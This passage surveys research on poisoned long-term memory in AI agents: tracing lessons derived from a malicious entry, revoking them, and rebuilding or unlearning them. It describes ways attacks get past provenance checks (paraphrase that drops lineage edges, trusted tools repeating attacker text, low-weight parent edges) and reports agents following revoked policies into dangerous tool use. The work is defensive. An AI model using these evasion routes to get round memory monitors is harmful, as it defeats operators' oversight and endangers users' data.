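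MemLineage also allowed all four legitimate workflows in the scripted tests, but none of those workflows combined outside material with a sensitive action. When Ouyang and Hou tested such combinations, a simple gate that refused any sensitive action with outside material in the prompt blocked all 13 legitimate actions. Checking the source of each value, such as the recipient of a payment, allowed nine of them and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values. Marking too much therefore need not mean blocking every legitimate action, if the operator can trace each part of an action to its source.

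They also tried to defeat their own system. The attack succeeded when the agent recorded no parents, when the bad parent's weight (0.2) was below the threshold (0.3), and when a five-step chain weakened the last edge. Stricter settings stopped all three, but one of them, refusing sensitive actions based on entries without parents, also blocked a legitimate instruction that a user had saved directly.

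In every attack Ouyang and Hou tested, the system either rejected the attacker's entry or had already labelled its source as untrusted. But if a trusted colleague like M turned out to be malicious, the store would have labelled *m* as trusted when M wrote it, and *a*, *b* and *c* would have inherited that label. The operator would have to change the label on *m* and recompute the label of every entry derived from it. The stored parents and weights make this possible, but they didn't test it.

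The bookkeeping takes far less time than a call to a language model. Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved entries took about 0.7 milliseconds. Using a judge adds another model call to each write.

### Following tainted text through an agent's run

Security researchers have long used taint tracking to follow untrusted data through a program. They mark the data when it enters, copy the mark to anything the program computes from it, and raise an alarm if marked data reaches a sensitive operation. This works because each instruction in an ordinary program has known inputs. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) adapts the idea to language models, which can rewrite a text completely or act on it without repeating any of it.

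Their system, NeuroTaint, audits an agent's log after the run. It stores marks alongside each saved memory and restores them when an agent retrieves that memory, even days later. When the agent does something sensitive, such as sending an email, NeuroTaint takes every marked source that leads to that point and applies these checks in turn:

1. It looks for a unique code that it added to the source text earlier.
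2. It looks for shared sequences of characters.
3. It compares the meaning of the two texts, using numerical representations of each.
4. It repeats the comparison with short sections of the source, in case one bad paragraph sits in a long harmless page.
5. If none of these finds a link, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action with neutral text in place of the source.

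The last check can catch influence even when none of the source's text appears in the agent's request, such as when a poisoned page persuades the agent to use a different tool. But the language model only predicts what would have happened, and NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent.

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted material influenced the agent's action. NeuroTaint found 187 of those 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200, for a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 93.5%. FIDES, an earlier system that mainly checks whether a path exists from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. Its many false alarms resemble what linking everything would produce, but it also missed many cases in which the influence was indirect or crossed sessions.

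| Evidence needed to find the link | Cases | Found by NeuroTaint |
|---|---|---|
| Added code | 15 | 15 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 45 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 |
| Similar meaning in one section | 15 | 15 |
| Predicted change of action | 40 | 37 |

Most misses came from repeated paraphrasing or from memories that an agent retrieved later. These are also the usual ways that one lesson leads to another. Recall was lowest on the widely used memory system Mem0, at seven out of ten. Most false alarms came from texts on the same topic or facts that the model already knew.

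The even split between real and harmless cases also inflates the precision. If 10 of a store's 1,000 lessons descended from *m*, and NeuroTaint had the same error rates on lessons as on this benchmark, it would find about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 79 others. An operator could still review those 88 lessons by hand more easily than all 1,000. Users can add their own sensitive operations, which could include saving a lesson, but the benchmark didn't test that use.

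### Authority that a summary can't change

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that an attacker can too easily manipulate decisions about which sources influenced a text. The agent's summary might omit the link to a bad source, a trusted tool might repeat the attacker's words, or several planted entries might appear to confirm each other. Louck's alternative, TMA-NM, sets what a memory may authorise based on where it came from, and rewriting the memory cannot raise that authority.

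As in the firewall Xu and colleagues proposed, a monitor labels each entry by the channel it arrived through. Anything a model or tool produces gets the trust level of the least trusted input to that call, which applies the coarse rule to labels. Before an important action, the monitor checks whether the critical value, such as the account that will receive a payment, came from an untrusted entry. If it did, the action needs support from two independent trusted sources or the user's fresh approval for that exact action.

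Louck used a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified system can reach. The simplified system had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and required two trusted sources. With origin labels, the checker found no unsafe action in any of the 3,270 reachable states. It did find a way to cause one when the labels were absent, or when the monitor relied on the text or on edges that the attacker could alter. The attacker stored a bad entry, the agent paraphrased it, and the paraphrase authorised the action.

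A second check starts from every state that satisfies a chosen safety condition, including states the small system can't reach, and confirms that no single step breaks the condition. Louck then argues by hand that the same reasoning holds for any number of entries and sessions. There is not yet a fully machine-checked proof for stores of unlimited size.

The guarantee assumes that the monitor identifies the true source of each entry, that the attacker cannot forge labels or control the user's approvals, and that the trusted sources are independent. When Louck let the attacker take over two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring a third source brought the success rate back to zero.

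In the model, a paraphrase can also change edges but never an origin label, so the result against lineage applies only to edges that rewriting can remove. MemLineage with coarse weights would normally keep the edge when an agent summarises a page it has just retrieved. Louck's experiments have the same limitation, because they compared TMA-NM with a version of lineage tracking that Louck wrote, which trusts an entry when the edge is missing. Across eight language models, 47% of attacks that disguised their source got past this version, and none got past TMA-NM.

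A stricter version of lineage, which refused to act when an edge was missing, stopped all the attacks that relied on summaries. But it also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear, and it failed to stop 74% of the attacks in which a trusted tool repeated the attacker's words. TMA-NM stopped every attack in this test and allowed all the legitimate actions, because it bases its decisions on an entry's origin and doesn't rely on the edge.

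Origin labels can also survive consolidation. Louck connected TMA-NM to Mem0, which rewrites and merges what it stores, and kept the labels in the monitor's own record. Attacks succeeded in half of 96 episodes without the defence and in none with it.

However, a label such as "untrusted" isn't enough for removing M's influence, because it can't distinguish lessons that descend from M from those that descend from any other outside contributor. The operator would still need edges or source identifiers. Louck also leaves memory shared between agents out of scope. Like Xu and colleagues' firewall, the monitor has no suspicious value to check in *c*.

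### What existing systems record

Most agent systems record less than MemLineage does. In their survey of evidence tracing and execution provenance, Wang and colleagues compared what the systems in 71 works record. The following examples show the range.

| System | What it records | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | observations and later reflections on them | stream of memories |
| A-MEM | memories and links between them | linked notes |
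| AgentOps and AgentTrace | steps from all parts of a run | structured log |
| Agent-Sentry | sources of the values in tool calls | provenance graph |
| FIDES | trust and confidentiality of data | labels checked during the run |
| NeuroTaint | untrusted sources and what they reach | labels checked afterwards |

The links in a system such as A-MEM help agents find related memories, but a link between two lessons on the same topic doesn't mean that one produced the other. None of the seven memory systems that the survey rates fully supports handling conflicts between memories or checking them against evidence. The systems that come closest were built for security and observe the memory from outside.

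The survey also sorts edges by how they were obtained. The software that runs an agent can log which entries a step used and what it produced, but whether an entry affected the output always has to be inferred. Edges based on an agent's own statement of its sources are the weakest, because a model may cite something it didn't use or use something it doesn't mention. MemLineage's coarse edges are logged and its judge's edges are inferred, so a system that uses both should store them separately.

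Wang and colleagues advise designers to log whole steps and spend the remaining effort on making those steps repeatable, because even a log of every word can't show what would have happened otherwise. They also found no reported protection against later changes to the log in the observability systems they reviewed. MemLineage, which isn't in their comparison, does report such protection.

### Tracing without lineage

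An operator who discovers M in a store without edges may still know where each entry came from. *memorywire* (2026), which defines a common format for memory operations, tests seven recovery procedures on 30 malicious entries of five kinds. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1. The score combines how much poison a procedure removes, how much useful memory it keeps and whether the poison returns. Software that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing, because the poison consisted of plausible false facts.

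Even so, the procedure didn't eliminate the entangled entries. When an entry lacks a usable source record, the operator has to reconstruct its connections from what remains, and each available method misses different ones.

Searching for similar text is the easiest method to start using. In NeuroTaint's results, comparing meanings found 75 of the 85 cases that needed it, which gives some idea of the method's accuracy. But NeuroTaint had already narrowed the candidates by following recorded marks, so searching an entire store would probably raise more false alarms. It could also miss *c*, as a search for the word "backup" could.

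Two other methods start from a bad answer and look for the text that caused it. RAGForensics, from *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), retrieves the entries most relevant to the question, identifies those responsible for the wrong answer, and repeats until none of the top results is poisoned. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tries to find the exact characters responsible within the retrieved text. Neither method traces forward from a known root to lessons that haven't yet caused a bad answer.

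Timestamps can rule out any lesson last changed before *m* entered the store, since it can't contain anything from *m*. Retrieval logs narrow the list further. An operator can take every lesson from a session in which an agent retrieved *m*, then every lesson from sessions that retrieved those, and so on. If the log is complete, this reconstructs the coarse rule after the fact, including all its false alarms.

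Tool-call logs often don't show where an agent got its information. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) distinguishes agents that search their memory with a tool, which leaves a log entry, from those whose framework inserts memories into the prompt automatically. When the attacker's information was available only through a logged search, the log showed that search before the harmful action in all 289 successful attacks. When the framework supplied the information, the tool-call log had no record of its source. Operators can record the source by logging the framework's retrievals too, and common monitoring standards already have a format for them.

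The same experiments show that the order of events is weak evidence of an attack. Agents doing harmless work also look things up before sending messages, and across tests of 13 models, between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions showed the same pattern as an attack. If 1% of sessions contained an attack, fewer than 4% of the sessions flagged by this pattern would be real attacks. Leong had earlier recommended the pattern as a first filter but withdrew that advice after these results. The experiments concern memories that lead to actions, but there is the same reason to doubt that a lesson came from *m* just because an agent wrote it soon after retrieving *m*.

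Rerunning a task without the suspected entry tests influence more directly. This usually worked for Ahad and colleagues, but they were investigating harmful reports and could check whether the violation stopped. NeuroTaint predicts what a rerun would show, and its prediction was right in 37 of the 40 cases that depended on it. Neither experiment reran the writing of a lesson to see whether an earlier lesson had shaped it.

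That would take more than one run, because a model's wording varies between runs of the same prompt. Suppose an operator regenerates *a* ten times with *m* in the prompt and ten times without it. If eight of the first ten versions skip the backup and only one of the others does, *m* probably caused the omission. With just one new version to compare with the original, the operator couldn't tell which differences were due to *m*. Testing *c* takes longer. If *m* was never in the prompt for *c*, there is nothing to remove, so the operator has to regenerate *a* without *m*, then *b* from the new *a*, and then *c* from the new *b*.

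## 2026: Withdrawing and rebuilding derived lessons

Once an operator has traced the lessons that descend from *m*, agents have to stop using them. Many memory systems can mark a record as revoked without deleting it, which preserves the evidence and lets the operator reverse a mistake. The mark only helps if something checks it before the record reaches an agent.

### Revoked records that agents still follow

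In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested this on five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. They gave each system an old policy that permitted a harmful action and a newer one that prohibited it. In one scenario, the old policy allowed agents to send personal data to outside vendors. An agent then received the records that best matched an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The study covered nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials of each combination.

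The old policies came from the organisation itself, so this tested outdated records rather than an attack. However, a revoked malicious lesson would go through the same retrieval step.

Revocation failed in three ways. When the researchers supplied the policies as plain text, mem0, langmem and cognee stored both policies without recording that one had replaced the other. Zep marked the old policy as replaced in six of the nine scenarios but didn't expose the mark to the application, so the application couldn't filter on it. Graphiti exposed the mark but still returned the revoked policy, as did mem0 when the researchers switched off its filter for expired records.

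To measure the harm, Shen and colleagues wrote the mark directly into Graphiti and mem0, with mem0's filter turned off. Both systems returned the revoked policy in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. The agents saw only the text of the two policies, so they couldn't tell which was current.

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
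| Check on the action the agent chose | 18.1% |
| Filter that drops revoked records before the agent reads them | 0% |

The abstract's conclusion that no system enforces revocation by default is too strong. When the researchers wrote the mark directly, mem0 withheld the revoked policy under its normal settings, and langmem and cognee deleted it. These safeguards failed when the systems had to detect the replacement themselves. An operator who has identified *m* can write the mark directly, so the main check is whether every agent's search applies the filter.

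### Conclusions that outlive the revoked record

The filter does not block conclusions that an agent has saved based on the revoked policy. In a further test on Graphiti, an agent first decided without the filter. If it chose the unsafe action, the researchers saved that decision as a new record. Other agents then worked on related tasks with the filter on. They took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs at the first step and 83.1% at the third. The filter removed the old policy each time, but the new record carried no revocation mark. The same would happen in the staging example if the operator revoked *m* and left *a* in service.

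The rate was much lower, between 7.5% and 12.8%, when the decisions went through Graphiti's ordinary process for saving memories. That process kept only 22 of 358 decisions as active records. In 19 of those 22 runs, the next agent took the unsafe action despite the filter. Graphiti therefore limited the damage mostly by discarding agents' conclusions, which a store designed to collect lessons is less likely to do.

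A second agent reading the same store was a poor safeguard. Shen and colleagues asked a reviewing agent what the policy required, without directly showing it the first agent's decision. With the filter off, the reviewer repeated the first agent's unsafe choice in 96.3% of the runs where the first agent made one. This fell to 81.7% when the first agent's decision wasn't saved, so most of the agreement came from both agents reading the same old policy, and the saved decision added to it.

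### Why deletion alone falls short

Deleting *m* avoids the need for a filter but leaves the same gap. In tests by Yao and colleagues, an agent read an item from memory and used it in an answer, a summary or a plan. When the researchers then deleted the memory record, the item still leaked in 86 to 100% of cases, exactly as often as when they did nothing. Some memory systems only rank old records lower, and *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agent memory, points out that the right query can still retrieve them.

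Deleting a bad memory and everything derived from it can leave an agent without information it needs. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that misread a button label, "Attach to Private Task", as "Add to Private Task". The error passed from the original observation into a derived fact and then into a short saved answer. After a full reset, the agent answered "Edit" because it had also lost useful context. Another method, which used a language model to judge what to repair, deleted all three bad memories but then generated the wrong label again. The paper's own method replayed the steps, wrote corrected versions of all three memories and got the right answer. This is a single case chosen to illustrate that method.

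Records outside the traced set can also support the same conclusion. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) planted 456 secrets in long conversations, along with ordinary messages that implied them, then deleted each secret and everything derived from it. The assistants answered fewer questions about the secrets afterward, but a model given the surviving related records directly could still work out 85 to 99% of the secrets.

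The study is about privacy, but a poisoned lesson could return in a similar way, through the logs of successful migrations that agents ran without a backup. An operator therefore has to trace contaminated sessions as well as contaminated lessons, and keep the logs of those sessions out of later consolidation.

### Selective revocation and replay

Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, describes a recovery method that reruns only the steps that wrote contaminated memories. Every saved object lists its parents, and the operator supplies the malicious roots. Recovery then has four steps:

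1. The system follows the parent lists forward to find every saved memory that descends from a root.
2. It revokes those memories.
3. It reruns the steps that wrote them, leaving out the revoked inputs or using clean replacements it has already made.
4. If it can't find clean inputs for a step, it returns to a checkpoint and reruns everything that came afterwards, which is a rollback.

In the staging example, the system would rewrite *a*, *b* and *c* in that order and leave the rest of the store unchanged. Like Retro, it reruns only the affected steps, but it rewrites memories without repeating the agents' original tasks. That works only if the log of *s* is clean. If *m* had already influenced the session itself, the system would have to use a rollback.

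Uyar argues that the recovered memory is independent of the roots under four assumptions:

- All influence between sessions passes through saved objects that the system tracks.
- The record of parents is complete.
- The list of roots includes every real one, though it may include innocent ones too.
- Rerunning a writing step on the same inputs gives the same output.

A language model often breaks the last assumption, but this may matter least, because a new version of *a* made only from clean inputs contains nothing from *m*, however the model words it. The assumption about roots is harder to satisfy. An operator who misses one of M's lessons will use it as a clean input and write its advice into the replacements.

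The main tests used a deterministic program in place of a language model. Each of the eight task sequences had four sessions. The agent read a malicious file in the first session and collected useful facts in the second. The system then learned which file was malicious. The third session tested whether the attack still worked, and the fourth tested whether the agent remembered the useful facts. The table gives the results for a memory made of separate entries that the agent searches.

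| Method | Attack success | Useful facts retained | Model calls after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Delete the root | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Reset everything | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Revoke without replay | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Rollback | 0 | 0.75 | 17 |
| Selective replay | 0 | 0.75 | 9 |

Selective replay retained as much as rollback but used 9 calls instead of 17. Runs with no recovery made 8 calls, presumably to carry out the last two sessions, so the repair seems to have taken about one call with selective replay and nine with rollback.

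The recovery score in *memorywire* distinguishes these methods because it uses the harmonic mean of the share of poison removed and the share of useful memory kept, which is zero if either share is zero. Revoking without replay would therefore score zero. A method that permanently removed all the poison and kept 75% of the useful memory would score about 0.86.

Selective replay saved no calls when the memory was a rolling summary, which the agent rewrites as it goes. Each version draws on the one before, so contamination soon reaches everything the agent has kept. The system classified the shorter repair as unsafe every time and used a rollback instead, which took the full 17 calls. Stores that consolidate everything into a few long documents may have the same problem.

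Uyar also ran two of the task sequences with a real model, Qwen2.5-14B, running each three times with selective replay and three times without recovery. The attack persisted in all six runs without recovery and stopped in all six with selective replay. In the runs with replay, the agent also completed the follow-up tasks and retained the useful facts. In one sequence, a malicious travel document contained an instruction to consult a restricted file about reimbursements. The system revoked four memories and reran two writing steps. Afterwards the agent used the public travel policy again and retained the daily meal limit for contractors. These runs didn't include rollback, so the comparison of how much work each method requires comes only from the deterministic tests.

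### When replay gets expensive

How much an agent has to redo depends on when the bad item arrived. Yao and colleagues treat everything a running agent did after reading the item as contaminated. If a session has $T$ steps and the item enters at step $\tau$, the agent must repeat

$$T - \tau + 1$$

steps. For an item that enters at step 90 of 100, that is 11 steps. For one that enters at step 5, it is 96, so replay saves almost nothing over starting again.

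In their tests, replay required the model to process 133 tokens (short pieces of text) on average, compared with 1,235 for a full reset. But half of the later turns in these sessions were unrelated to the item, and the system had information about which ones. Without that information, reusing the clean beginning of the session reduced the number to 202 tokens. A company that discovers *m* after six months can't count on a ninefold reduction, since little of its later history may be so clearly unrelated.

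Replay also depends on old logs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that some systems can't lawfully or safely keep complete records of what agents did, and that others shouldn't because the likely harm outweighs the records' value for diagnosis. If the operator has deleted the log of *s* for one of these reasons, nobody can rewrite *a* from it.

### MemoRepair: withdraw first, rebuild afterwards

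Zhao and colleagues designed MemoRepair for stores in which some affected items would take too many resources to rebuild or can't be rebuilt at all. It begins by withdrawing everything reachable from the root along influence edges. In the example, it withdraws *m*, *a*, *b* and *c* at once, before anyone knows how much of each is sound.

MemoRepair then determines how it could replace each descendant. It can rerun an ordinary program that produced a stored result, or have a model rewrite a summary or procedure from clean material. For a skill trained into a model's weights, it uses an unlearning method. If none of these is possible, the descendant stays withdrawn.

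After choosing which replacements to build, MemoRepair makes them in order, so that a new *b* can use the new *a*. It tests each replacement and returns it to service only if it and everything it was built from have passed. If the new *a* fails, *b* and *c* have to wait.

Withdrawing everything first deprives agents of sound advice while the repair runs. Skipping this step cut the repair time by about half, but all the contaminated items stayed in use until the repair finished. The delay seems worthwhile for a script that could destroy a database, but an operator might reasonably skip the withdrawal for a lesson about formatting.

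The tests need to cover what the item does as well as its form. When Zhao and colleagues checked only whether replacements had the right structure, the false-pass rate was 88.6%. Checking only whether they worked on tasks reduced it to 29.8%, and the full set of checks reduced it to zero. Both the structure check and the task check could miss a new version of *c* that has valid syntax and completes a migration but skips the backup. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a replacement that passes their tests may still be wrong in some future situation.

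### Choosing which lessons to rebuild

MemoRepair gives each item a value $w$ and a rebuilding cost $c$, and scores it as

$$w - \lambda c$$

The operator sets $\lambda$ according to how much cost matters. The system then picks the set with the highest total score, on the condition that it can't include an item without everything that item needs. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the lessons have these values and costs:

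| Lesson | Value | Cost | Score | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, order of the scripts | 1 | 6 | −2 | nothing |
| *b*, guide to staging migrations | 6 | 2 | 5 | *a* |
| *c*, migration script | 1 | 4 | −1 | *b* |

Rebuilding *a* alone isn't worthwhile, but *b* needs it, and the two together score 3. Adding *c* would lower the total to 2, so the best choice is to rebuild *a* and *b* and leave *c* withdrawn. Agents can then follow the written guide or create a new script when they next need one.

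The choice depends on $\lambda$. Below 0.25, adding *c* also raises the score, so the system rebuilds all three. Above 0.875, even *a* and *b* together score below zero, so it rebuilds nothing. Zhao and colleagues used 0.3 in their main experiments, and at that value the system would still rebuild *a* and *b* in this example.

Three lessons are few enough to compare every option by hand, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially. MemoRepair avoids checking them all by turning the choice into a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly. It links a source to each item with a positive score, and each item with a negative score to a sink. Each link's capacity is the size of the item's score. Links that cannot be cut connect each item to what it needs. The cut with the smallest total capacity that separates source from sink gives the best set. In the example, the source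 connects to *b* with capacity 5, and *b* leads through *a* to the sink with capacity 2. The smallest cut removes the link of capacity 2, which leaves a total of 5 − 2 = 3.

### How much MemoRepair recovers

Zhao and colleagues compared MemoRepair with six memory systems that don't trace descendants: Mem0, Zep/Graphiti, MemR³, A-MEM, O-Mem and TierMem. They used records from ToolBench, a collection of tasks that call online services, and MemoryArena, which has tasks that span several sessions. The six systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in service. MemoRepair left none, but this follows from its design because the researchers gave it a complete record of influence edges, so the comparison mainly shows how much remains in service without tracing.

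Rebuilding was much less successful than withdrawal. The table compares the share of candidates returned to service by MemoRepair and by a version that tried to rebuild every candidate it could. The last column gives MemoRepair's cost as a fraction of that version's.

| Reason for repair | Benchmark | MemoRepair | Trying everything | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source deleted | ToolBench | 22.4% | 24.6% | 0.61 |
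| Source deleted | MemoryArena | 5.1% | 5.5% | 0.62 |
| Source corrected | ToolBench | 45.1% | 48.8% | 0.57 |
| Source corrected | MemoryArena | 33.1% | 35.6% | 0.76 |

The selection rule loses only a few percentage points and saves roughly a quarter to two fifths of the cost, so it isn't the reason so little returns after a deletion. Many derived items, particularly on MemoryArena, can't be rebuilt because they need the deleted source as an input. These percentages also exclude items that MemoRepair had already classed as impossible to rebuild, so the share of all affected items that returned may be even lower.

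Rebuilding works better after a correction because the operator supplies a new version of the source. This suggests that an operator who knows the truth about *m* should replace it with a lesson such as "back up the staging database before a migration" instead of removing it without a replacement. The new lesson would also provide a basis for including a backup in the new *b* and *c*.

The paper calculates its score for the effect on tasks from how many of the items in each task were missing or outdated, not from whether agents completed the tasks. The results therefore give good evidence about which items MemoRepair can replace, but less evidence about how much the replacements help agents.

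### What a few missing edges can do

MemoRepair withdraws only the items it can reach by following recorded edges. When Zhao and colleagues removed a small share of those edges, a large part of the contamination stayed in use.

| Influence edges lost | Affected items left in service |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

Small losses add up along a chain of lessons. If each edge has a 1% chance of being missing, the trace reaches a descendant $n$ steps away with probability $0.99^n$. In the staging example, *c* is three steps from *m*, so the trace misses it about 3% of the time. It misses a descendant 20 steps away about 18% of the time. That is close to Zhao and colleagues' 17.7%, but they don't give this as the explanation for their result, and the similarity may be a coincidence. In real stores, a lesson may be reachable by several routes, so losing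 one edge doesn't always hide it. But losing an edge close to the root can hide everything after it.

This is a strong reason to log every lesson in a writer's prompt rather than rely on a judge to pick out the influential ones. NeuroTaint did well on its own benchmark but still missed 6.5% of the cases of influence. If a store lost edges at a similar rate, MemoRepair could leave most of the contamination in place.

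### Smaller prompts, fewer descendants

Logging everything in the prompt avoids missing edges but makes operators withdraw far more. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write memories from ten long conversations and counted everything in its prompt as a parent. They then removed a random 1% of the messages, along with every memory descended from them. This removed 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, and 3.8% when it wrote from only four messages at a time, without earlier memories.

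Simple probability explains most of the difference, as it does for the false alarms that spread through prompts. If each message has a 1% chance of removal, a memory that draws on four messages has about a 4% chance of losing at least one, and a memory that draws on a hundred has a 63% chance. The session summaries drew on more than 180 messages on average, counting those behind the earlier summaries. A malicious contributor's lessons may cluster around one topic, so removing them could affect fewer memories than removing the same number of random messages.

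In these tests, the agents' answer score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the removal and returned to 27.9 once the model had rewritten the affected summaries from the surviving messages. MemoRepair recovered far less after deletions, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. One likely reason for the difference is that Ameur and colleagues kept all the other original messages, which gave the model plenty of clean material.

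Smaller prompts also led to better answers before any removal, with a score of 31.8. This may not carry over to lessons about how to do a task. A fact such as someone's address fits in four messages, but an agent may need the log of a whole session to learn that the migration scripts must run in order. Even so, a store could keep most of the benefit by showing old lessons to the model that writes new ones only when it needs them.

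### Skills trained into weights

Some agents learn a skill through further training on past sessions, which puts the lesson in the model's weights as well as in the store. Withdrawing the text doesn't change the weights. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-weight model that had a trained add-on for using online tools. They repaired the weights with LUNE, an unlearning method that trains the model on negative examples. In the table, suppression measures how far the model stopped reproducing the removed material.

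| Repair | Actions that used outdated stored items | Suppression in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.7% |
| Weights only | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Store only | 0% | 12.5% |
| Both | 0% | 86.4% |

Neither repair could replace the other. The 0% for repairing only the store covers only stored items. The weights had barely changed, so the agent could still act on what it had learned from the bad material. In a separate comparison, full retraining raised suppression to 91.8% but took 8.4 times as much computation as LUNE. None of the other unlearning methods matched it. Approximate unlearning has often failed against real poison in ordinary models, so an operator who has the resources to retrain the add-on from clean sessions should probably do so.

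*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines backflow, in which the weights and the memory store contaminate each other again. A model that still retains the removed material may repeat it during a task, and the agent may then save it as a new memory. An old memory can also bring the material back into the prompt and later into training data. The paper's method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, cleans the memory first so that the bad material isn't available while the weights change. It then trains the model to respond to the removed questions much as an untrained model would, while continuing to train it normally on the data it should keep.

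In a test of the method on medical exam questions, a membership inference attack scored 0.637 on the original model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Cleaning only the memory lowered the score to 0.621, changing only the weights lowered it to 0.583, and doing both lowered it to 0.552. This supports treating memory and weights together, but the removed questions were ordinary, not poisoned. Earlier experiments on poisoned models found that membership inference results can look reassuring while the poison remains.

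The method could also be dangerous after an attack because of how it handles shared memories. Its formal definition requires removing everything derived from the deleted material, but the procedure keeps an item if another source still supports it. In the staging example, the procedure could keep *b*, including its advice to skip the backup, because the clean lesson *k* still supports it. Wang and colleagues also note that their tracking may miss information that passes between agents through a shared store.

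### Actions already taken and copies held elsewhere

None of these methods reverses what agents have already done. If *c* has run and the migration destroyed data, a corrected script won't bring the data back. An operator can counteract some actions, for example by refunding a payment or cancelling access that an agent granted, but can't make someone forget an email they have read. The retrieval log can help the operator find the sessions to check, since it lists every session in which an agent received a withdrawn lesson.

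If replaying a session reruns the agent's tools, it can repeat actions such as sending a payment. Yao and colleagues avoid this by simulating tools that have outside effects.

Records of past actions can also restart the contamination. In another test, Shen and colleagues gave agents decoy tools, such as a command line and a way to send data out. Agents that received a revoked policy used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs and saved a record of what they had done. A second agent repeated the action in 42 of those 62 cases. When the researchers filtered revoked records out of the second agent's search, it still repeated the action in 13 cases, because the first agent's record of the action remained.

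Copies of the lesson itself may survive on disk. Ameur and colleagues asked mem0 to delete every memory about three secrets, then found all three in its files. One was a history database that keeps the text of deleted memories by design. This is already a failure for a secret, but a poisoned lesson in an old file does no harm until somebody restores a backup or rebuilds a search index from it and agents can retrieve the lesson again. Operators therefore need to keep a list of withdrawn entries and apply it after every restoration.

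Ameur and colleagues encrypt each memory with a key computed partly from the keys of the memories it was derived from. Destroying an original memory's key makes all its recorded descendants unreadable, including those in backups, without anyone having to find them. In their largest test, an attacker had all the files and current keys. The attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion and 67 when each memory had an independent key, but none when the keys were linked.

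Because destroying keys is permanent, an operator who accuses the wrong contributor can't recover the lost lessons. Investigators also lose evidence they may need to trace the attack. It makes sense to withdraw poisoned lessons first and destroy the keys only after the investigation and any rebuilding are complete.

Even linked keys don't reach copies that left the store earlier. Another team may have exported script *c*, or a user's agent may have saved its own version of *a*. The original source may also remain available. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) includes this case in its benchmark, since an agent can use its tools to find information again after its weights and memory have been cleaned. If M's advice is also on an internal web page, any agent that reads it can write *m* back into the store.
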